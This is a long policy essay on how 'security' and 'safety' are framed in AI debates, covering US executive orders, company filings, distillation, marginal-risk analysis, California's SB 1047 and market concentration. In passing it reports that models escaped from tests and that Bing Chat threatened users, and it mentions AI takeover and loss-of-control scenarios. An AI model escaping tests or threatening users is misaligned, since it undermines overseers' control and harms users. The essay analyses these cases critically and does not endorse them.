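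Carvao (2025) noticed a contradiction in Lutnick's language. The secretary promised both that innovators would no longer be limited by national security standards and that CAISI would make sure their systems met those standards. The promises are consistent only if he meant different standards, and he did not say how they differ. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more favourable and describes the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That is a fair description of the testing, but it leaves out the tasks about dominance and foreign rules, which make the institute an advocate for American models as well as their tester.

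#### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Where the order applies, agencies also "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old term, according to the text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that existing statutes and contracts keep their wording. The new term has the same definition that federal law already gave artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people set.

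That definition of Super Intelligence would include an email spam filter. Stevenson's persuasive definitions change what a word describes but keep the feeling attached to it. Trump did the reverse with a new name that describes the same technology and adds only admiration. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying in December, "It's not artificial, it's super."

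This order took no duties away from any agency, but it makes one kind of safety argument harder to state. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, and arguments about losing control of AI often depend on this concept. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, which in the government's vocabulary would mean banning all AI. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve the term for models close to that level, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Even federal agencies use both terms. The order also required the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition, by 28 November according to Inside the Suits. Unlike the order itself, a new definition in statute could change which systems the law covers.

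### National security in the 2025 filings

The companies were using the language of national security well before governments renamed anything. In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on an AI Action Plan meant to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the filings from four large companies, each of which tied a request about its business to national security.

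- OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It wrote that state AI laws could hurt American competitiveness and undermine national security, and it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.
- Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome policy would decide. It asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models, so that there would be one national framework "focused on protecting national security".
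- Anthropic supported the aim of strengthening American dominance and asked for more energy. Without it, the company wrote, American developers might have to move abroad, and authoritarian regimes were already courting them. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system rapidly.
- Amazon wrote that policies promoting "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve economic and national security.

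These requests depend on national security to different degrees. OpenAI's argument about state laws needs four steps: the laws cost money, the cost slows American laboratories, the delay lets China take the lead, and a Chinese lead endangers Americans. A company could document the first two from its own records, for instance by showing which releases a law had held up, but none of the passages Abiri quotes contains such evidence. Google can reasonably argue that fifty sets of rules are a nuisance, but it would still have to show that the added cost affects anyone's security. Amazon's sentence is so general that it would fit almost any policy the company liked.

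Anthropic's point about energy is easier to defend. A data centre in an authoritarian country would put the weights within reach of that country's police, which directly threatens the model's security. The company also wants electricity for ordinary commercial reasons, but these are compatible with the security concern. Its request for government testing is different because the tests would apply to Anthropic's own models.

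The argument predates the current models. Abiri cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing, in which he called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing, where the government dropped a plan in 2023 to license generative AI services in advance but kept its rules on content.

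#### Abiri's criticism

Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the bargain in which a state gives up oversight to win the AI race and expects security in return. He argues that this makes sense only if the country's lead lasts, regulation would slow companies down substantially, and racing ahead without safeguards leaves the country safer overall.

He answers the first claim by reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He answers the second by noting that some companies find clear rules helpful, and that research on environmental law has generally found small effects on competitiveness. He answers the third by arguing that deregulation leaves people exposed to hacking and disinformation now, to wider access to biological weapons later, and eventually to systems that nobody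 controls.

His best point is that once officials accept that AI leadership is a matter of national security, they treat a choice between several reasonable rules as a question of survival, and leniency looks like the only patriotic answer. Nobody then has to say how much a given rule would slow AI developers down.

His case against a lasting lead is less conclusive than he suggests. A lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if a state used the time to repair its networks, or if the leading models sped up the research that produced their successors. His claim that deregulation slows innovation also goes beyond his evidence, because finding that regulation has small effects on competitiveness does not show that those effects are positive. He treats the filings as more uniform than they are. A company that asks the government to test its models, as Anthropic did, has not asked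 it to give up oversight, even if the company talks about dominance in the same filing.

### What safety means in defence engineering

If AI is a matter of national security, companies will want to sell it to armies, which already have their own definition of "safety". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI laboratories have borrowed the vocabulary of defence engineering and changed its meaning, a practice they call "safety revisionism".

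In the older practice, a society first decides how much risk it will accept. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of the method, had worked on the atomic bomb and did not oppose the arms race. He proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, about the same as the routine risks people already accept. He thought technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave the decisions about them to others. Once a society has accepted a level of risk, engineers turn it into a target for each safety function. One common scale has four levels, and a function at the second level may fail between once in a hundred and once in a thousand times it is needed.

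The safety case comes only after that. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by basing a "robustness target" on a safety case. They also object to claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", since nobody has said what counts as a catastrophe or how unlikely it has to be. A military officer who reads "safety case" may assume that the system has met the usual standard, when the company has chosen for itself how much risk other people should bear.

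Khlaaf and West's criticism of the order of steps is convincing, because a company cannot derive the acceptable risk from an argument that the risk is acceptable. Their call for numerical thresholds everywhere is less convincing. Failure rates suit valves and warning lights, but attackers look for the engineer's mistakes, and Qi and colleagues explain why past frequencies predict little about what attackers will do. Khlaaf and West also dismiss fears about models acting on their own as speculative, which is harder to defend now that several companies have reported models that escaped from tests. The lack of an agreed threshold for such behaviour is still a problem, and arguably a more urgent one.

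Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" and that winning it would take reliable power plants. Khlaaf and West reply that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable. They think Vance could contrast the two because people in AI had come to use "safety" for alignment and speculative dangers, so his listeners no longer associated the word with engineering.

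### Distillation: property, rivalry and harm

In July 2026, distillation became the main issue that brought all these meanings of security together. The letter Microsoft published calls it a "widely used technique" for improving and evaluating models, and warns policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. The signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern and want targeted legal and commercial measures against them. Officials used harsher language. Vance had already said in Paris that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI", and in July Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic describes large-scale distillation as a way around American chip controls.

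These positions are surprisingly compatible. Most developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and nobody objects. In the statement that Anthropic published, Dario Amodei even endorses the letter's call for targeted legal and commercial frameworks. The parties disagree about what an unauthorised copy does and to whom, which involves three separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Remedy that would fit |
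|---|---|---|
| Property: one company took something that belonged to another | Broken terms of service, false accounts, or a law protecting the outputs | Lawsuits, closed accounts, penalties for the company responsible |
| Rivalry: the copying strengthens a hostile state | Signs that the state's models would be much weaker without it, and that its army or police benefit | Chip controls, sanctions |
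| Harm: the copying puts people in danger | Tests showing that the new model gives dangerous help that people could not easily get before | Testing and limits on release, whoever trained the model |

Any one of the claims can be true without the others. A French start-up that used false accounts to copy a model's advertising text would wrong the model's owner without strengthening any army. If a Chinese laboratory bought a licence to train on a model's outputs instead of taking them without permission, the property claim would disappear, but the effect on national power would be the same. An American company that distilled its own model, removed the refusals and published the result could endanger the public without taking anything from anyone.

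The research definition of security partly supports the property claim. Lin, Sun and Shroff list model extraction, in which an attacker steals a proprietary model, among the attacks that AI security should prevent. A company whose rival has collected millions of answers through fake accounts can therefore say, in the ordinary technical sense, that it has a security problem. This does not show that the nation has one, but the word "theft" makes the difference easy to miss, because a theft by a foreign company sounds like an act of the foreign state.

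Amodei does argue for the step. He writes that an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the United States is behind the distillation operations, and that they can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. This is the kind of claim needed for the rivalry row of the table, and intelligence agencies could partly check it. He does not claim that distillation makes models more dangerous to the public, and he relies on testing before release to address danger to the public.

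#### Chip controls as a safety argument

Amodei's case against distillation depends on his case for chip controls. He argues that developers get more capable models by using more computing power, and that China can produce only a limited number of advanced chips, so it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so a Chinese developer can use it to get a better model than its chips would otherwise allow. He concludes that the government should stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, pursue smugglers and deter large-scale distillation.

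Amodei's case for chip controls is mostly about national power, as he says himself. He calls them "the most efficient and direct way" to stop an authoritarian state from gaining a military advantage. The controls could also protect the public indirectly, by hampering the training of models that American law cannot reach, some of which might help criminals or escape control. They do nothing about dangerous models trained in the United States.

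When Chinese models lag, supporters can say that the controls work, and when one comes close, as K3 did, they can blame smuggling and distillation and ask for stricter controls. Either explanation may be correct. But because supporters can fit both outcomes to their argument, testing it requires other evidence, such as estimates of how much computing power Moonshot used and how much worse K3 would have been without the copied outputs. Abiri's objection also applies, since a gap that closes within months gives the controls little time to achieve anything. Amodei could answer that this is why he wants the loopholes shut.

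Chips are also easier for a government to control than model outputs. It can count chips, inspect shipments and prosecute smugglers, whereas outputs are text that millions of paying customers receive legitimately every day. The company that runs the model therefore has to take most of the measures against distillation and decide which customers look suspicious. In October, for example, Anthropic stopped users, including honest customers, from editing their conversation history with Claude.

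### When the government used the argument against Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic became subject to export controls. Trump had signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists its purposes together as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States the global leader in AI. The order asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before publication. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

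Later that month came the action against Fable and Mythos, while Anthropic and the White House were disputing the severity of a security vulnerability.

This episode involves all three kinds of security. A vulnerability is a weakness in the model. It matters to the public if someone can exploit it to get help with an attack that they could not get elsewhere. Export controls are meant to protect the nation against foreign rivals. Justifying export controls by pointing to a vulnerability takes evidence about how easily people could exploit it, who would do so and what they would gain. The disagreement over severity was about this evidence.

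Companies that sell closed models had reason to think that the language of national security would mostly burden others. The June action shows that officials can use it against an American company that has a closed model and has long supported export controls. Amodei continued to support those controls afterwards, which was consistent, because someone can favour keeping chips from the Chinese army and still think that the government misjudged a flaw in Claude.

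The episode shows why it matters which kind of security a company appeals to when it asks for state power. Anthropic's framework suggests limits on an agency's power to block a model, such as requiring the agency to go to court first. Export controls generally let the executive act on its own judgment of the risk, leaving the company to argue afterwards.

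## Risk: compared with what, and who must prove it

The June dispute over the flaw in Anthropic's models was about the size of a risk, which depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year and would kill 10,000 people. On average it would kill 100 people a year, the same as a road where 100 people die every year. Few people would treat the two risks alike. Anyone can count the road deaths, while the 1 per cent is an estimate about something that may never have happened. And hospitals that cope with 100 deaths spread over a year may collapse under 10,000 casualties in a week.

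In a dispute over a single model, the total risk matters less than how much the model changes it, because people could attempt an attack without AI or with the models they already have.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what is possible without it. "Marginal" here means "additional", as it does in economics. In everyday English it also means "slight", so a legislator who hears about the marginal risk of open models may think someone has measured the risk and found it small.

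Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method for judging the misuse of open models around this idea. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst has to:

1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that exist without them;
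4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found six incomplete. Without claiming that the six were wrong, they concluded that these studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the danger.

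Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two threats. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for weak points in software. Attackers already had such tools, some of them free, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair the weak points first. A closed model might not have stopped the attackers either, because looking for weaknesses is often legitimate work. They judged the added risk considerable for sexual images of people who have not consented, which already had real victims. People had long made such pictures with Photoshop, but an open image model can be adapted to depict a particular person, and someone with no skill can then use the adapted version on a laptop. Developers of closed image models could block these requests.

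The low figure for software dates from February 2024 and depended on two stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to good tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The break-in at Hugging Face casts doubt on the second. Closed models carried it out, so it is no direct evidence about open ones, but it shows abilities that nobody had to consider in 2024. Because the assumptions are explicit, readers can see which part of the analysis needs redoing.

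Several of the authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. That is a reason to check their choice of cases, but their method did produce a finding against open image models. They also say that the method does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk and cannot account for unforeseen dangers, and that they left out scenarios in which AI takes over.

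The American government asked a similar question in the same period. President Biden's 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the report in July 2024. Zoe Lofgren summarised its advice in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), writing that the government should not restrict open-weight models at this time but should actively monitor them in case risks appear. The monitoring is harder to carry out. Casper and colleagues (2026) still list tracing the spread and use of open-weight models as an unsolved technical problem.

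Newer work by Tse and colleagues extends the method to accidents, whereas Kapoor and colleagues considered only deliberate misuse. For example, a developer who fine-tunes an open model on ordinary data can unintentionally weaken its safeguards, and a flaw in a popular model passes into the products that people build on it. Tse and colleagues estimate likelihood and severity from where people use the model, who might attack, what the model enables attackers to do, and how well society would cope. They also distinguish "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, from "yellow lines", which are early warnings that should trigger stronger precautions.

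Casper and colleagues recommend testing a model after deliberately tampering with it, since a determined attacker would do the same. They also recommend releasing models in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Both methods provide evidence for the fourth step early enough to affect the release decision.

### One release, several baselines

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline, which is the situation an analyst compares it with. In an example with invented numbers, the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1.0 per cent in a world without AI, 1.2 per cent if people have only closed models, and 1.5 per cent with the open models that anyone can already download. A company then publishes a new open model, and the chance rises to 1.6 per cent. The attack would kill 10,000 people.

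| Baseline | Chance at the baseline | Points added | Extra deaths expected per year | Whom the comparison suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models already available | 1.5% | 0.1 | 10 | The developer of the new open model |
| Closed models only | 1.2% | 0.4 | 40 | A seller of closed models |
| No AI | 1.0% | 0.6 | 60 | A campaigner against advanced AI |

All three subtractions are correct, but only the 0.1 is the effect of the new release. The 0.4 also includes the effect of every earlier open model, and the 0.6 includes the effect of closed models as well. A seller of closed models who cites the 0.4 leaves out the 0.2 points that closed models added.

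Which baseline is right depends on the decision. An official deciding on this one release should use 0.1, because refusing it would not bring back the models people already have. But that figure can badly mislead a legislator writing a rule for the next ten years. Suppose the rule allows any release that adds less than 0.2 points. Ten more developers could each add 0.1, obey the rule and truthfully say that their own model changed very little, but together they would raise the chance to 2.6 per cent.

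A developer can reduce the number further by arguing that a rival will publish an equivalent model next month anyway. If that is true, the developer's release adds 0.1 points for only one month. But the rival can make the same argument about the developer. A limit on total risk would close this loophole, but it would restrict the last company to arrive because of risk that earlier companies had added.

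The added risk also depends on how long a model stays available. A closed model that adds 0.1 points can be withdrawn after a year, but if an open one adds 0.1 points every year for ten years, the chance of at least one attack in that decade rises from about 14.0 to 14.9 per cent.

The change can also be negative. If the new model helped defenders more than attackers, the chance might fall to 1.4 per cent. The signatories of the July letter would need this kind of result to support their claim that openness leads to safety.

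Nobody could settle any of this by waiting to see what happens, because the attack would come about once in 67 years at a risk of 1.5 per cent a year and about once in 63 years at 1.6 per cent. For rare disasters, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of what a model can do or trials in which volunteers attempt harmless versions of the dangerous steps. For frequent harms such as fraud, police records and victims' reports can show a change within months.

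### Two defaults

In the letter Microsoft published, the signatories favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against "premature restrictions" on open models. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei wants questions about attackers and defenders "empirically answered by rigorous pre-release testing". Both sides appeal to evidence and accuse each other of assuming the answer.

People disagree about what should happen while evidence of harm is missing. Some would let a developer publish until those who want a restriction show harm, while others would make the developer wait for test results. The concept of marginal risk does not settle who should carry the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues put it on those who want restrictions, since they would have policymakers consider further steps once research has shown a significant added risk.

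Either default will sometimes be wrong. If a harmless model has to wait, its developer loses money and defenders get a useful tool late, but the model can still be released afterwards. A dangerous open release is permanent. That is a good reason to test the most capable open models first, but a weak reason to hold back a model that is clearly behind those already available.

Even with testing, evaluators must choose a baseline. They may find that a new model can explain how to culture a pathogen, when a model that people downloaded last year explains it equally well. Blocking the new one would then protect almost nobody. Amodei uses two baselines. When he asks whether open models pose an "increased risk", he compares them with closed ones. When he argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop misuse, he compares the ban with the present situation, in which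 criminals can get the models anyway. Both comparisons are fair because they concern different decisions.

The word "demonstrated" is also ambiguous. The signatories mention evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in the same sentence, so they may accept a dangerous ability shown in a test as a demonstrated harm. If so, their position is close to Amodei's, and the remaining dispute is whether the tests should be compulsory and who may act on them. If they mean that somebody must already have suffered, open image models met the standard years ago. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The signatories do not mention this harm or propose any protection against it. The second reading would also allow protection against an attack that kills thousands only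 after one had happened.

### The letters on California's SB 1047

California had a similar argument in 2024, over closed models as well as open ones. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, was meant to prevent disasters such as mass deaths from a weapon or more than $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explains that the bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care in writing and following a safety and security protocol that included testing procedures.

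#### "Standards that don't exist"

Many opponents argued that nobody yet knew how to do the testing. In May, a coalition asked the legislature, in a letter published by the software industry association SIIA (2024), to wait until the National Institute of Standards and Technology had finished its own work. In June, Meta objected to a "mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety tests the bill called for (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). In August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained that the lack of standard safety metrics would make audits difficult, especially for start-ups.

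Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the most careful version of this argument. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on federal guidance nobody had written yet, so a company could hardly know whether it was obeying the law.

That is a fair objection to penalties. But without a reliable test for whether a model could cause a catastrophe, nobody can reliably say that it could not. The companies kept releasing new models while this uncertainty held up the law. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily promised to carry out safety tests. A company can sincerely promise to do its best and still object to being fined for failing, but it is harder to explain why tests good enough to reassure the public are too immature to describe to a regulator.

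#### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told a committee of the state assembly that it did not support the bill as it stood. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic could point to its own safety policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting. When the company first applied the policy to a product launch, it found many ambiguities.

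Anthropic suggested that developers should publish safety plans of their own design and that the state should punish them for lying about those plans. A developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it. The state could also step in against an imminent catastrophic risk, but Anthropic otherwise wanted the law to concentrate on "actual catastrophes". That position is closer to the July 2026 letter than to what Amodei asked for in the same month. The fear of a lawsuit deters companies least from causing the greatest harms, because no company could compensate for tens of thousands of deaths.

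The legislature then amended the bill. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, cite this letter as an example of a company using the immaturity of evaluation to argue against regulation. They quote Amodei's remark that this immaturity is a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They do not quote his next sentence, where he argues that it also shows the benefit of pushing companies to develop the science. He then praises the bill for creating that incentive. The letter therefore does not support their point well, and the July letter would have been a better example.

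Anthropic also gave a timeline for its argument. It said that serious misuse might become possible within one to three years, and that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three, once best practices were better established. Amodei called for mandatory testing 23 months later, roughly on schedule, but best practices are only partly established. He wants the tests to cover alignment, and researchers still disagree about how to measure loss of control, so his 2024 argument still counts against that part of his 2026 proposal. In the meantime, he had described his "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. He had feared that the bill's precise tests would go out of date, and he supported Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which turns the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

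#### Other reasons to say no

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. He argued that the federal government should handle chemical, biological and nuclear dangers because they were matters of national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Kwon did criticise the choice of state agencies to enforce the bill, but he did not rely on the argument that testing was immature, or say that any of the duties the bill placed on developers were impossible. OpenAI had argued that testing was immature a year earlier. Yew and Judge cite a 2023 filing in which it called the evaluation of risks and capabilities "nascent" and suggested that governments should help it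 mature.

Others argued that the harm itself was unproven. Lofgren thought the bill neglected demonstrable problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, in favour of hypothetical ones. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, and cited Kapoor and colleagues. But they had studied only open models, and made the weaker claim that there was too little research to tell. In September, CCIA (2024), another trade association, published a coalition letter asking for a veto because the threats "in no way appear to be imminent".

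Andreessen Horowitz also applied the marginal comparison to SB 1047 itself. It argued that existing law already forbids people to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, so a law aimed at AI would bring "little marginal benefit". But those laws punish the attacker, who has little reason to fear prison if he expects to die in the attack, while SB 1047 was aimed at the company whose model might help him.

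R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected early on to the burden of proof, saying that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. No one can prove that about a general-purpose tool, just as a car maker cannot prove that no one will ever drive into a crowd. The amended bill required reasonable care, which a company can show by describing what it did.

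### Waiting for evidence

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and wrote that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, use his message as one of their examples. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that a government which refuses to act until it has a great deal of evidence may never get it, because companies hold much of it and nobody makes them share it. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

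Existing evidence also covers some risks better than others. Researchers can easily count a model's openly insulting remarks about a group, but subtler prejudice is harder to measure and tends to remain after training removes the insults. New kinds of disaster have no record beforehand. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings.

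Casper and colleagues also quote Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who argued in 2024 that regulators should take new approaches only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". This makes an answer to a research question a condition for new law. By Casado's own account the marginal risk was still unclear, so under his condition the law would stay as it was. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, also wanted governments to pay for research independent of the developers.

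Part of the criticism concerns motives. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades demanding more proof in order to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three cautious quotations come from those debates. One is from a cancer doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress about SB 1047. They also report that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), a prominent call for high standards of proof, did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors.

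The guessing game shows that the same words can serve very different causes, but it is little help in judging whether Lofgren was right. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was denying it. In 2024 nobody could point to a mass killing that AI had made possible. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single group. The undisclosed ties are more serious, because readers could not take them into account.

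The best reply to their argument is that premature rules can also do harm. Anthropic warned in July 2024 that detailed requirements might lock the industry into poor practices, and that state agencies might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Andreessen Horowitz cited the 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", whose limits a modern smartphone would exceed. It also expected lawyers to advise companies to list every conceivable risk in their safety declarations, so regulators would learn very little from them. Anthropic also worried that such failures can discredit later and better rules.

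These objections are strong against laws that prescribe how a company must test, but much weaker against laws that make it publish the tests it has already done. Casper and colleagues recommend something close to the second approach. They list 15 goals for policies that would produce evidence, and find that seven jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the European Union, could all do more to reach them. Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, with published safety plans and penalties for false statements, was also a policy of this kind. Disclosure has risks too. Andreessen Horowitz feared that competitors and criminals could obtain confidential reports through public records requests, though a law can allow companies to withhold dangerous details.

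Disclosure alone is not enough to decide whether to release an open model, because the evidence may arrive after the weights are public. Someone has to say in advance how much evidence would be enough. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* asked for research on the marginal risk of AI for each type of threat, but Casper and colleagues object that nobody could tell when such a goal had been reached. In the July 2026 debate, the signatories likewise did not say what would count as a demonstrated harm, and Amodei did not say how much added risk should block a model's release.

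## Concentration of AI in few companies as a safety risk

Evaluators can test a single model to estimate how much releasing it would increase a risk. The signatories of the July letter also see a danger in the market as a whole, and object to concentrating advanced AI "behind a small number of closed models", regardless of what each model can do. Their objection draws on technical, commercial and political concentration, which need different remedies.

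### Three kinds of concentration

Technical concentration means that many systems depend on the same component, which engineers call a single point of failure because one fault can reach all of them. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few general-purpose models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a flaw in one model can spread to everything built on it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) adds that a firm cannot see how many others rely on its supplier or remove the shared weakness through its own precautions. The remedy is variety, spare capacity, and supervisors who track common suppliers, as British financial regulators already do for cloud computing.

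Commercial concentration means only a few companies sell a product, so customers pay more or find it hard to leave. Governments can respond with competition law and rules that make it easier to switch suppliers or enter the market.

Political concentration means that a few people can make decisions for many others who have no effective way to challenge them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, gives the example of three large companies that sell masses of data to a government, which uses it for surveillance. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes a smaller case. Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen its product's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. It reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision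 was its to make. The remedies for political concentration are courts, elections, independent oversight and legal limits on what anyone may do with AI.

Technical concentration hurts people only when a model goes wrong, whereas political concentration can hurt them even when every model works as its owner intends. Each kind can also occur alone, even in a competitive market. If ten companies sell the same open-weight model, they may compete on price, but a flaw in the weights affects all their customers. A government that buys surveillance tools from ten competing suppliers can still hold a great deal of unchecked power.

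### From few providers to "compounded" risk

In the letter published by Microsoft, the signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe and that concentrating advanced AI behind a few of them "compounds that risk". They give three reasons. The first is that concentration creates single points of failure, which is a safety risk in the technical sense. The second is that it "weakens competition", which is a commercial risk. The third is that it leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", which could be a commercial complaint about dependence or a political one about power.

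The technical reason is the best of the three, though it assumes that different models fail independently. Suppose ten hospitals use AI, and any model has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If all ten use the same model, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all lose it on the same day. If they use ten different models, the chance that at least one hospital has a failure rises to 9.6 per cent, but the chance that all ten do is practically zero. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with different models there is almost always a hospital with working AI that can take patients from the others.

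The signatories do not say why the faults would be unrelated. Bengio and colleagues report that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. Distillation might make this worse, because a model trained on another's outputs could inherit some of that model's errors.

Downloads of open models can also become concentrated among a few developers. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Independent developers and online communities then took much of that share, but the researchers saw signs that by 2025 downloads were consolidating again around the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

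Open weights do protect customers against one common failure, the sudden loss of a supplier. When export controls took Fable and Mythos offline in June, businesses that relied on them had to find alternatives, whereas a business with its own copy of an open model could have kept working.

The commercial argument for competition supports a conclusion about safety only if competition makes developers more careful. It may do so where customers bear the harm, because a hospital can drop a model that makes mistakes. But if a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers and cannot punish it by switching to a competitor. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* fear that competition makes developers less careful. Scott (2026) explains in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that they want international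 help in slowing down because no company or country wants to fall behind while others race ahead. The signatories of the July letter may be right that competition lowers prices and spreads the gains of AI, but they offer no evidence that it lowers the risk of disaster.

The political reason is also incomplete, because the signatories do not explain how influence becomes harmful or why the available means of correction fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain both, since concentration alone does not establish one.

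Concentration could reduce some of the risk that critics say it worsens. A few companies that run every powerful model have fewer accounts to watch, and can warn each other about a customer who asks for help with a poison. That advantage would have to be weighed against the damage a thief could do by breaking into one of them.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Four days after the letter appeared, Mark Zuckerberg made the political argument much more fully in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article that calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He argues that if only a handful of institutions have superintelligence, they will gain a controlling influence over economics, science and politics, even if they have the best intentions. He also argues that no single system could be good to everyone, because people's values conflict. He would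 therefore give everyone a superintelligence to direct for themselves, and he expects them to act as a check on one another and on the large institutions.

He illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win in court with a bad case. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer than it is now. The example is persuasive partly because a court already has a judge and rules that bind both sides. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that people have to design checks and balances, and that rivals without them can collude or end up in an arms race.

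Lawyers can also answer each other's arguments, but owning an AI as good as the attacker's does little to protect a person who catches an engineered virus. Such attacks worry the other side of the dispute. Axios contrasted Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who fear concentrated control, with Amodei and the supporters of the pacing petition, who fear that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. The contrast is slightly oversimplified, because the danger Amodei ranks highest, an authoritarian state with unmatched AI, also involves concentrated power.

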